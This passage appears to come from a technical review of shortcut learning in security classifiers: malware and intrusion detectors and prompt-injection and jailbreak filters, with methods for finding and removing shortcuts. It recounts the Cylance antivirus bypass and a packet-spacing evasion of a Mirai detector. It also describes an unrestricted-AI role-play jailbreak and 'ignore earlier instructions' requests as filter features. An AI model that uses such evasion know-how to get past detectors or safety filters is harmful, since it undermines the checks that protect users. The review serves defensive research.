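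Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied language models that make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their method did not require a rule or a correlation in training data. A separate model read 30 applications per task and suggested attributes that might affect the outcome. Their program then wrote versions of each application with and without an attribute and compared the decisions using McNemar's test. It found effects of gender and race that other researchers had already found by hand, along with new ones, such as one model's preference for Spanish speakers in hiring.

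At the usual 5% significance level, testing 100 features that have no effect would produce about five positive results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of attributes they tested. They also checked their program by planting 40 hidden biases in a model, and it found 34. A malware or prompt-attack team could check its own search in the same way, by planting a known shortcut in a detector's training data. The published method discards any attribute that a model openly gives as a reason, but the team would have to keep those attributes, because a detector's shortcut matters whether or not the detector reports it.

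Other researchers start from a model's outputs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies a reward model, which scores a language model's replies during training. The method used the reward model's scores for 50 pairs of replies to derive six possible biases, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language.

Automatic editing is a weak point of these methods, because a language model asked to change one property often changes others. A quality check removed 42% of the attributes in Arcuschin and colleagues' study, mostly because the edits introduced other differences. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes stricter rules. The editor must leave even awkward phrasing alone and may mark an edit as impossible, and a separate model judges the result. A failed edit gets one correction, and the program discards it if it fails again.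 Discarding failures keeps the pairs clean, but the result then applies only to inputs where a clean edit was possible, and a detector may behave differently on the others.

### Untested features and combinations

A paired test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Using language models to suggest features makes the list longer but not complete. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that their program cannot find a bias that its model never suggests. In five runs on one model, the program found an effect of English proficiency only four times. A leave-one-source-out test can warn of a problem no one has thought of, but it does not identify the cause.

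Features can also act together. Li and Zhao's SecAlign model, for example, reacted to words such as "override" mainly in texts that also contained security vocabulary. To detect this, a developer needs four versions of each input: with neither feature, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose the false-positive rates are 3%, 4%, 5% and 40%. The features add one and two percentage points separately but 37 together, so 34 points come from the combination.

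The opposite can happen when either of two features is enough to set off an alarm. If a detector flags any file that is packed or unsigned, it will still flag a file that is both after someone only unpacks it or only signs it. Testing one change at a time would therefore make both features seem irrelevant. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed such overlapping patterns together, which measures their joint effect but not how much each contributes.

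Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty suspect features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and there are more than a million ways to set each of the twenty on or off. Developers have to choose which combinations to test, and AMI is little help in choosing. In the example of logins from abroad, each of the two facts would have an AMI of about zero, even though together they determine the label.

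## Finding shortcuts by examining the model

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a serious flaw in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They had bought a copy and studied which features of a file its model used and how much each one counted. The model was strongly biased towards rating files as safe if they contained material from one video game. If a malicious file contained some of that material, this bias usually outweighed all the signs of malice.

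The flaw affected about 85% of the malicious files the researchers tested, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that publishes software vulnerabilities. Cylance found 50% in its own tests. The product scored files from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the WannaCry ransomware's score rose from −1,000 to 545. Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the announcement.

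There are two explanations for the preference. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files in training, and that his company's model may have overestimated how good some of them were. That would be shortcut learning, whereas Ashkenazy blamed a design decision. He said Cylance had whitelisted certain families of programs to stop false alarms on them, and had then given them too much weight.

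The CERT Coordination Center partly supports Ashkenazy's explanation. Its notice mentions unusual design choices that gave the product a whitelisting function, but it also describes over-reliance on specific details as a common weakness of machine learning. Both explanations could be right. If the whitelist caused most of the preference, the case is weak evidence about shortcut learning, because people chose that rule. Scoring the same files with the whitelisting switched off would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

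In its reply, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one component in certain circumstances. However, the researchers had also run malicious files on a machine with the product active, and the product had not stopped them. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked a testing firm, SE Labs, to try the same technique and others on the new version. The product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The CERT Coordination Center still expected that attackers could fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this expectation on neural networks in other fields, and knew of no public evidence on whether program files are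 harder to manipulate.

Ashkenazy and Zini had to work out the model's features from the outside. A developer has the model and its training data, and can examine them in several ways.

### Attribution

Attribution divides a detector's score for one input among the features of that input. In a linear detector, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Fomin gives an example from a linear classifier of prompts that uses sparse-autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt asked the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and to explain some dangerous chemistry. The classifier gave it a score of 0.896, and these were the five largest contributions:

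| What usually activates the feature | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English or encoded text | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Jailbreaks that ask for two modes | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |

Fomin concludes that the classifier correctly identified several signs of an attack. Most of the features fit the prompt, but the third does not, because the prompt was in plain English. Two features that contributed less, for garbled characters and multilingual text, don't fit either. The feature descriptions may be inaccurate, since they only summarise the texts that activate each feature most strongly, or the classifier may have relied partly on something irrelevant. We can't tell which from the attribution.

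A list of the largest contributions can also mislead. A score of 0.896 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.896/0.104), or 2.15. The ten largest contributions add up to 59.67, so everything else contributed about −57.5. The smallest of the ten was 2.27, only 4% of their total, but removing that feature alone would have brought the raw score below zero and reversed the decision.

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so attribution methods have to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. Some use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if an input value changed slightly. Perasso and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much malware detectors relied on padding. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. For an image, the result is a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered.

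In a well-known success from 2019, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was more common on horse pictures than on others, so the researchers concluded that the network was using it. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a highlighted watermark supports that conclusion. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in the third, none did.

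The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The other networks did about as well on both kinds. Attribution should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for the first group.

The link between watermark and label in training had little effect on how much importance the methods gave the watermarked area. For all five methods tested, it explained at most 3% of the variation in importance, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45%. The methods highlighted watermarks even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. Their heat maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

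Clark and colleagues point out that a network may need to respond to an uninformative watermark so that it can discount it and recognise the animal underneath. But this cannot explain the results for networks trained without watermarks. The horse network may well have used its watermark, but the heat map would probably have highlighted it either way.

The same doubt applies to Perasso and colleagues' padding results. To measure how much of the response to padding came from training, they could train the same detectors on files whose padding is unrelated to the label and compare the shares.

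### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to pictures in one class. To confirm which models relied on the added mark, they added it to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with the mark. They counted a model as relying on the mark if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

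The study covered three kinds of explanation: attribution, concept activation, and a ranking of the training examples that most influenced a decision. In concept activation, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how strongly the model's output responds to that concept.

When the researchers knew which mark to look for, attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but both had trouble with the blur. Attribution also raised false alarms. Its heat maps could highlight the tag even for a normal model, so a user could easily have concluded that the model relied on it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65–0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46–0.61 for normal models.

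Someone who does not suspect that a model relies on a tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from normal and tag-reliant models on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not reveal the reliance. Their results only partly support this. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or nearly weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ.

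But a difference between two heat maps does not show that a model has learned a shortcut, because maps also differ between networks trained in the same way on clean pictures. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, measured this difference as 7.5 with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. When one of the networks had instead learned from pictures with a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor, the difference was 15.9.

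The paper's abstract says explanation tools have difficulty detecting even simple shortcuts. This is hard to reconcile with its results section, which says the larger difference suggests that the tools should be able to identify them. The difference is clear, but measuring it required a second network trained on clean pictures, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would not have. The sensor pattern cut accuracy on one set of ordinary pictures from 87% to 40%, but it was nearly invisible to people, and a developer looking at a single heat map could easily miss it.

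*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. It reports that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a shortcut, but that people often cannot perceive it. Software might be able to use that information, but it would still need to learn from models with known shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested how people use explanations. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

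| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, so people hesitated but did not reject it. Only the group that received both a warning and the concept scores rejected it. The influential training examples also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they may simply have made people more cautious.

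These experiments all used pictures, where anyone can recognise a tag or a watermark. But highlighted bytes in a program file mean little until an analyst works out what they encode. Some pictures also need an expert to interpret them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites a study in which radiologists judged whether a model's heat maps highlighted the lungs or arrows and image borders.

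### Surrogate trees

Attribution explains one decision at a time. A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that imitates the whole detector, so that an expert can read its rules. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed a tool called Trustee that builds such a tree in four steps:

1. Run the detector on its training data and record its decisions, which replace the original labels.
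2. Train a tree on a random sample of these decisions, typically 30%. Find inputs where the tree and the detector disagree, add them to the data again and repeat, typically 50 times. Keep the tree that agrees best with the detector.
3. Cut the tree down to the few branches that cover the most inputs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically ten times, and keep the tree that agrees best with the others.

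The last step is there because the result depends on the random samples. When the researchers left it out, a few of the 50 trees they built agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

Fidelity is the agreement between the tree and the detector. Trustee measures it with the F1 score, treating the detector's decisions as the correct answers. Mohammed and Zhang used Trustee in their packing experiment to find the compiler's "QQSV" string. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to published models for computer networks, and the trees' fidelity was at least 0.99 in every case.

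One of these models was a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection that hides its contents, from other traffic. It used the first 784 bytes of each session, and its designers had reported precision and recall of 99.9% or more. Trustee reproduced all its decisions on the test data with a tree that checked only three bytes, none of them related to encryption. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the others had, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. For instance, byte 49 was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the rest.

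The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to values typical of other traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN recording. The table shows the results of changing these bytes and then larger blocks.

| Bytes changed | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
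| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference, so the tree had not described how the network reached its decisions. The tree could match every decision because many other header bytes also separated the two classes. High fidelity shows that the tree's rules are enough to reproduce the network's decisions on that data, but not that the network uses those rules. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the headers. The larger changes then confirmed that the network depended on them.

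The tree was also a poor guide in a case study of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending private data from its memory. The detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It had learned from CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public collection of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, but its first rule alone picked out every Heartbleed example by checking whether the longest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the classes almost as well. The simulated attacker had left each connection open between messages, which made these times unusually long.

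Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server had leaked its data. The random forest identified none of them. The researchers treat this as proof that the forest had learned an accident of the simulation, and it is strong evidence of that. But the new attacks had packets of about the same length as the old ones, so the tree's first rule should still have caught them. The forest must have depended on other features too, probably including the timing. Packet length would have been a reasonable feature, because the attack works by making the server send too much data.

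A third detector, nPrintML, received each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on data from the same collection. The top of its surrogate tree checked bits of the "time to live", a counter that limits how many times routers can pass a packet on. Linux normally starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. The counter indicated who had sent a packet because, in the simulation, most attacks came from one Linux machine, one type came from a Windows machine, and the attackers were outside the ordinary users' network.

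The researchers removed these bits and retrained the detector, then repeated the process with other prominent features. When only one optional header field was left, the F1 score was still 0.990. They also tested the original detector on about 4,000 connections from a university campus, using an existing intrusion detection system to label the attacks. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker checks a computer for open services. The intrusion detection system is also imperfect, but errors in its labels are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

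The surrogate tree helped to explain why the detector had caught any port scans. The detector had learned to flag connections with no second packet, as was the case for most scans in its training data. However, most scans on the campus network did have a second packet.

The fourth case was Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Its designers had tested it on an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and uses them to flood a target with traffic. The surrogate tree relied mainly on the number of packets in a given period, and the simulated attack had sent about six times as many per second as normal traffic. When the researchers spaced out some of the attack's packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores dropped to the level of harmless traffic. High volume is a fair sign of a flood, so this is a weaker example of a shortcut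 than the counter, but Mirai also searches for new devices to infect, and it could do that slowly.

In their 2025 follow-up, which also used Trustee, Willinger and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree cannot imitate every model adequately. They also suggest that an expert who investigates an odd-looking rule may sometimes find that it is legitimate and learn something from it. The expert has to make that judgement when using Trustee, and a tree with only sensible rules does not prove that the detector is sound.

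### Feature retention

A surrogate tree presents rules for an expert to judge, and an expert may not know which rules are accidents of the data. Fomin tried to identify such accidents automatically, by checking whether a feature keeps its weight when one data source is missing from training. The method suits linear classifiers, which have one weight for each feature. The retention of feature j is

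r(j) = the smallest value of w(j, without source i) / w(j), over all sources i

Here w(j) is the feature's weight after training on all the sources. A retention near 1 means the weight doesn't depend much on any single source. A retention near 0 means the weight almost disappears when one source is left out, and a negative value means the feature then counts towards the opposite label.

Suppose a classifier learns from office emails, which are all benign, and from two collections that mix jailbreaks with ordinary questions. One of its features responds to the layout of an email and another to requests to ignore earlier instructions.

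| Feature | Weight, all sources | Without emails | Without collection A | Without collection B | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email layout | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Request to ignore instructions | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The email feature lowers the score for malice, but almost entirely because of one source. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 3 27B, the share was 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

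Retention can reveal shortcuts that counting how often each feature is active would miss. Eight of Llama's 14 features were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a developer might have suspected them anyway. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and would have looked like useful signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset.

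However, low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. Six of the 14 depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, and the only other source devoted to that kind of attack was a related set of 114 prompts. A feature that correctly recognised password extraction would therefore also lose much of its weight without Mosscap. High retention does not prove that a feature is core either, because all the sources may share a shortcut.

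Fomin also adjusts attributions by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, and the features that dropped out had much lower retention than those that replaced them. That difference follows almost directly from the formula, so it is not evidence that the new lists are better explanations. Fomin did not test whether people would find the new lists more useful, leaving that to later work.

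### When other features take over

Deleting the 14 features changed Fomin's average AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Some individual datasets changed more, with one improving by 2.8 points and another getting worse by 2.4.

Fomin's explanation that other features made up for the loss is plausible, because the VPN detector was just as accurate after the researchers changed the three bytes in its surrogate tree, and nPrintML did almost as well without the counter. In both cases, the data contained many features that revealed the same accident. A developer who finds and removes one may be left with a detector that relies on the others.

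The 14 features may also have mattered less than their weights suggest. On average, only 47 of Llama's 131,072 features were active at each token, and a feature with a large weight that is rarely active affects few decisions. Fomin could test this by deleting 14 features with high retention and similar weights. If that also left the AUC almost unchanged, the original result would show little about shortcuts in particular.

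## Attempts to make classifiers rely on the intended signal

Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy, each targeting a suspected cause of shortcuts, so the results also test the explanations. If a detector relies on a word because the word accompanies attacks in its training data, adding harmless examples that contain it should reduce that reliance. If training favours the easier feature, reweighting the examples should help even when the examples stay the same. Researchers have also tried to remove information about where an example came from, and to define malice in writing.

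### Adding harmless examples with the suspicious mark

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a text filter for prompt injections that they later renamed PIGuard. They started with about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets, and then looked for words that the trained filter wrongly treated as signs of an attack:

1. Train the filter on the collected data.
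2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so every alarm points to a token the filter is biased against.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts, each containing one to three of those tokens.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new filter from scratch.

They tested the filter on NotInject, their set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, and on separate sets of attacks and ordinary harmless prompts.

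| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in more formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With the 1,000 harmless texts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the harmless texts more than halved the false alarms on NotInject without lowering detection, as the explanation predicts. The second row also fits the explanation. Li and Liu had added 435 attacks in 17 formats that were rare in the collection, such as emails and log files. These attacks were under 1% of the training data, but false alarms on NotInject rose by 11 percentage points. Because all the additions were attacks, the classifier learned to treat anything they had in common as a further sign of malice.

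An existing method for suppressing shortcuts cut false alarms on NotInject almost as much, to 13.3%, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of attacks. A word such as "ignore" is weak evidence of an attack, and a filter that disregards it loses that evidence. Harmless examples containing the word let the filter learn when it signals an attack.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject test prompts and the 1,000 training texts, using the same instructions. This weakens the NotInject result, because PIGuard could have learned to recognise harmless text written in that way. In Liu's later tests, PIGuard still raised false alarms on most harmless agent tasks.

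In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether this remedy works on harmless text from other sources. They trained two text filters, based on the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, then retrained them with 419 extra harmless prompts that used security vocabulary. One test set contained 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark, including security lessons and role-play. The other contained 872 prompts on similar topics from three public collections of conversations and instructions. The table gives average false-positive rates over five training runs.

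| Filter | Test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the benchmark | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The remedy almost eliminated false alarms on prompts like the added ones but reduced them little on other prompts. The drop for DistilBERT on public prompts was not statistically significant across the five runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped. F1 scores on ordinary held-out data barely changed, so they would not have shown the improvement or its limits.

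The filters may have learned a new shortcut, treating text that resembles the added prompts as harmless, while keeping the old one for everything else. Before the remedy, DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS, a collection that supplied no harmless training examples, compared with 18% and 5% of those from the two collections that had supplied some in paraphrased form. But the collections differ in content. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts with phrases such as "act as a", compared with 25% of the rest, and Shire and Kim found that phrasing mattered more than source. They did not test whether adding prompts from the public collections would help.

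Kale and Vishwanath added copies of attacked conversations, with the injection removed, to the training data. This also reduced false alarms on a kind of harmless text they had not added. Such closely matched pairs leave fewer accidental differences for a classifier to learn.

Newer filters do better on NotInject. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts in Li and Liu's tests. For the hardest third, where each prompt contains three suspicious words, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 10.6%, Qwen3Guard 3.5%, WildGuard 2.7%, and ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard 0%. But a filter can also get a low rate by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3% of NotInject in Li and Liu's tests, but caught only 28% of the attacks.

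### Balancing and removing features

Another way to change the data is to break a known correlation directly. If the company with the malware scanner rebalances its training files so that half of each class is packed, the push on the packing weight at the first training step falls from 0.23 to zero. But if 450 of the 500 benign files and 50 of the 500 malicious ones carry a digital signature, the push on the signature weight is 0.2 with or without the rebalancing, and the scanner will now learn to rely on signatures.

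Mohammed and Zhang observed a similar change in their packing experiment, where the detector switched from signs of packing to bytes from certificates. Removing fields from the data has the same limitation, as Jacobs and colleagues found with packet headers. These results support the idea that training uses any convenient feature that predicts the label, so a developer who removes one shortcut has to test the retrained detector for others.

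### Weighting the worst group

Other remedies keep the data and change how much each example counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, needs to know which group each training example belongs to. The scanner's files form four groups: packed malicious, unpacked malicious, packed benign and unpacked benign. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
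2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the detector to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the scanner gives every packed file a score of 0.96 and every unpacked one 0.04. The loss is 0.04 in the two majority groups and 3.22 in the two minority groups. If η is 0.01 and the losses stay the same, each minority group will have about 24 times the weight of a majority group after 100 steps. Relying on packing then increases the weighted loss, so the optimiser reduces the weight the scanner gives to packing.

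Group DRO fails if the detector can memorise the minority files, because the loss then approaches zero in every group and the group weights no longer make much difference. It therefore needs a strong penalty on large model weights, or training has to stop early. Bombari and Mondelli showed that such a penalty can increase reliance on a shortcut in ordinary training, but here it mainly prevents memorisation, while the group weights discourage reliance on the shortcut. Some versions also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because small groups tend to do worse on new data. If C is 1, this adds 0.22 for a group of 20 files and 0.05 for a group of 480.

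The developer has to know the shortcut in advance to assign the groups. That is practical for packing, which software can often detect, but not for an unsuspected habit of phrasing. The groups also shrink quickly when there are several shortcuts, a problem described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Ten yes-or-no shortcuts and two labels make 2,048 groups, which is more than the number of files in the scanner's training set.

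### Learning from early mistakes

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data:

1. Train an ordinary detector for a short time.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new detector in which each listed example counts several times.

The method assumes that the early mistakes are mostly minority examples. The theory supports this when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, since the early loss then rises on the minority group and falls on the majority. But mislabelled examples also count as mistakes. Suppose an analyst mislabels 5% of the scanner's 1,000 training files at random, and the first detector looks only at packing. Its list of mistakes will contain 38 correctly labelled minority files and 48 mislabelled majority files. The second detector's training will then give extra weight to more wrong labels than useful exceptions.

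Label noise is a serious problem for malware, where antivirus verdicts change over time. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes in its comparison a method that first corrects labels by checking each example against similar ones. However, if examples look similar because of the shortcut, such as two files that are both packed, this step could change the correct labels of exceptions to the shortcut.

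Fazla and Hashemi use two models to choose better training examples. They train the first with extra weight on the examples it classifies most easily, so that it learns the shortcut as strongly as possible. They then freeze it and train the second, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's output before computing the loss.

If the first model gives packed files a score of 0.96 and unpacked files 0.04, each of the 960 majority files starts with a pull of 0.04 on the second model, and each of the 40 minority files with a pull of 0.96. Each group's pull totals 38.4, so packing no longer gives the second model an advantage. This method makes use of gradient starvation, because the first model removes the error that the shortcut can explain and the second has to learn something else.

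Fazla and Hashemi calculate each example's difficulty separately under the two models and use both scores to choose a subset for ordinary training. They argue that a single difficulty score is misleading, since a common bird may look difficult only because its background is unusual. On Waterbirds, training on the selected 10% of the data raised accuracy in the worst group by 11.3% compared with ordinary training.

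Both methods treat whatever a model learns first as the shortcut. If a malware scanner receives unauthorised encryption as a single yes-or-no input, that core feature may be the easiest to learn. The methods would then give extra weight to the files where it fails, such as backup tools that encrypt documents, and could push the new detector towards worse features.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting assumes that a network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in its final layer. The developer freezes everything before that layer, collects a set with equal numbers of examples from every group, and retrains the final layer on it. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole network and needs group labels only for the balanced set.

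Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer on new data helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that the retrained layer became more robust because it moved towards the maximum-margin solution. Their experiments did not support this, as the layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of training steps. The maximum-margin results described earlier may therefore be a poor guide to classifiers trained for a normal length of time.

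The researchers then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the retraining set, using two image collections and two text collections. One text collection, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled for toxicity, with mentions of identity groups as the shortcut. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data. On CivilComments, the final accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start on data as balanced as the retraining set.

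Some methods achieve this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the first model's probability for the correct label. With γ set to 4, an example with a p of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a p of 0.9. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to the extra weight it gives minority examples. This supports the data-based explanation, since the method works by changing which features predict the label. But it also depends on the first model's mistakes, so wrong labels will distort its weights too.

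### Recent comparisons

The published comparisons mostly use images and measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group a model handles worst. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested remedies on small datasets, most of which had 1,000 images for training and validation and only eight training examples in each minority group. One remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters an image until the network changes its answer. A "teacher" then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the nine tests and the average of all nine.

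| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tissue images | Colour cast | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
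| Average of nine tests | – | 22% | 36% | 48% | 63% |

All three remedies helped on average, but each failed in at least one case. Last-layer retraining usually had a balanced set of only 32 images to learn from. These came from the original training data, although the method's inventors advise against reusing it. The method did best on the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 examples.

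CFKD's lead is less decisive than it seems. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped invent CFKD. The method would be harder to use for malware detection because it relies on altered inputs, and it is difficult to alter a program without breaking it.

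Developers also need group labels after training, to choose between versions of a model. In most of these tests, the validation data contained two examples from each minority group, so accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When the researchers replaced the true group labels with ones from an automatic clustering method, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the tissue images fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network.

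Methods advertised as needing no group labels often use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected the best version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, including methods that ignored groups in training. This treats the methods equally, but it overstates how well the ones that ignored groups would perform for a developer who does not know the shortcut.

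Just Train Twice was not part of the reproduction study, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports its worst-group accuracy as 67.3% on coloured digits, 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on celebrity hair colour. These figures were five to ten points below its average accuracy, so the method narrows the difference between groups but does not remove it.

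### Removing the source signal

Malicious-prompt classifiers perform much worse on datasets left out of training, and their inputs reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the influence of this information, six on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how each changed overall performance in the leave-one-source-out test.

| Intervention | Change (percentage points) |
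|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1/n, where n is the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Give the types of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Train against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

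None of the methods came near to closing the gap between ordinary tests and tests on unseen datasets, which was 8.4 points of AUC for Llama. The reweighting methods could not have helped much with datasets that contain only one class. If every AdvBench prompt is malicious, reweighting those prompts does not stop their origin from predicting the label.

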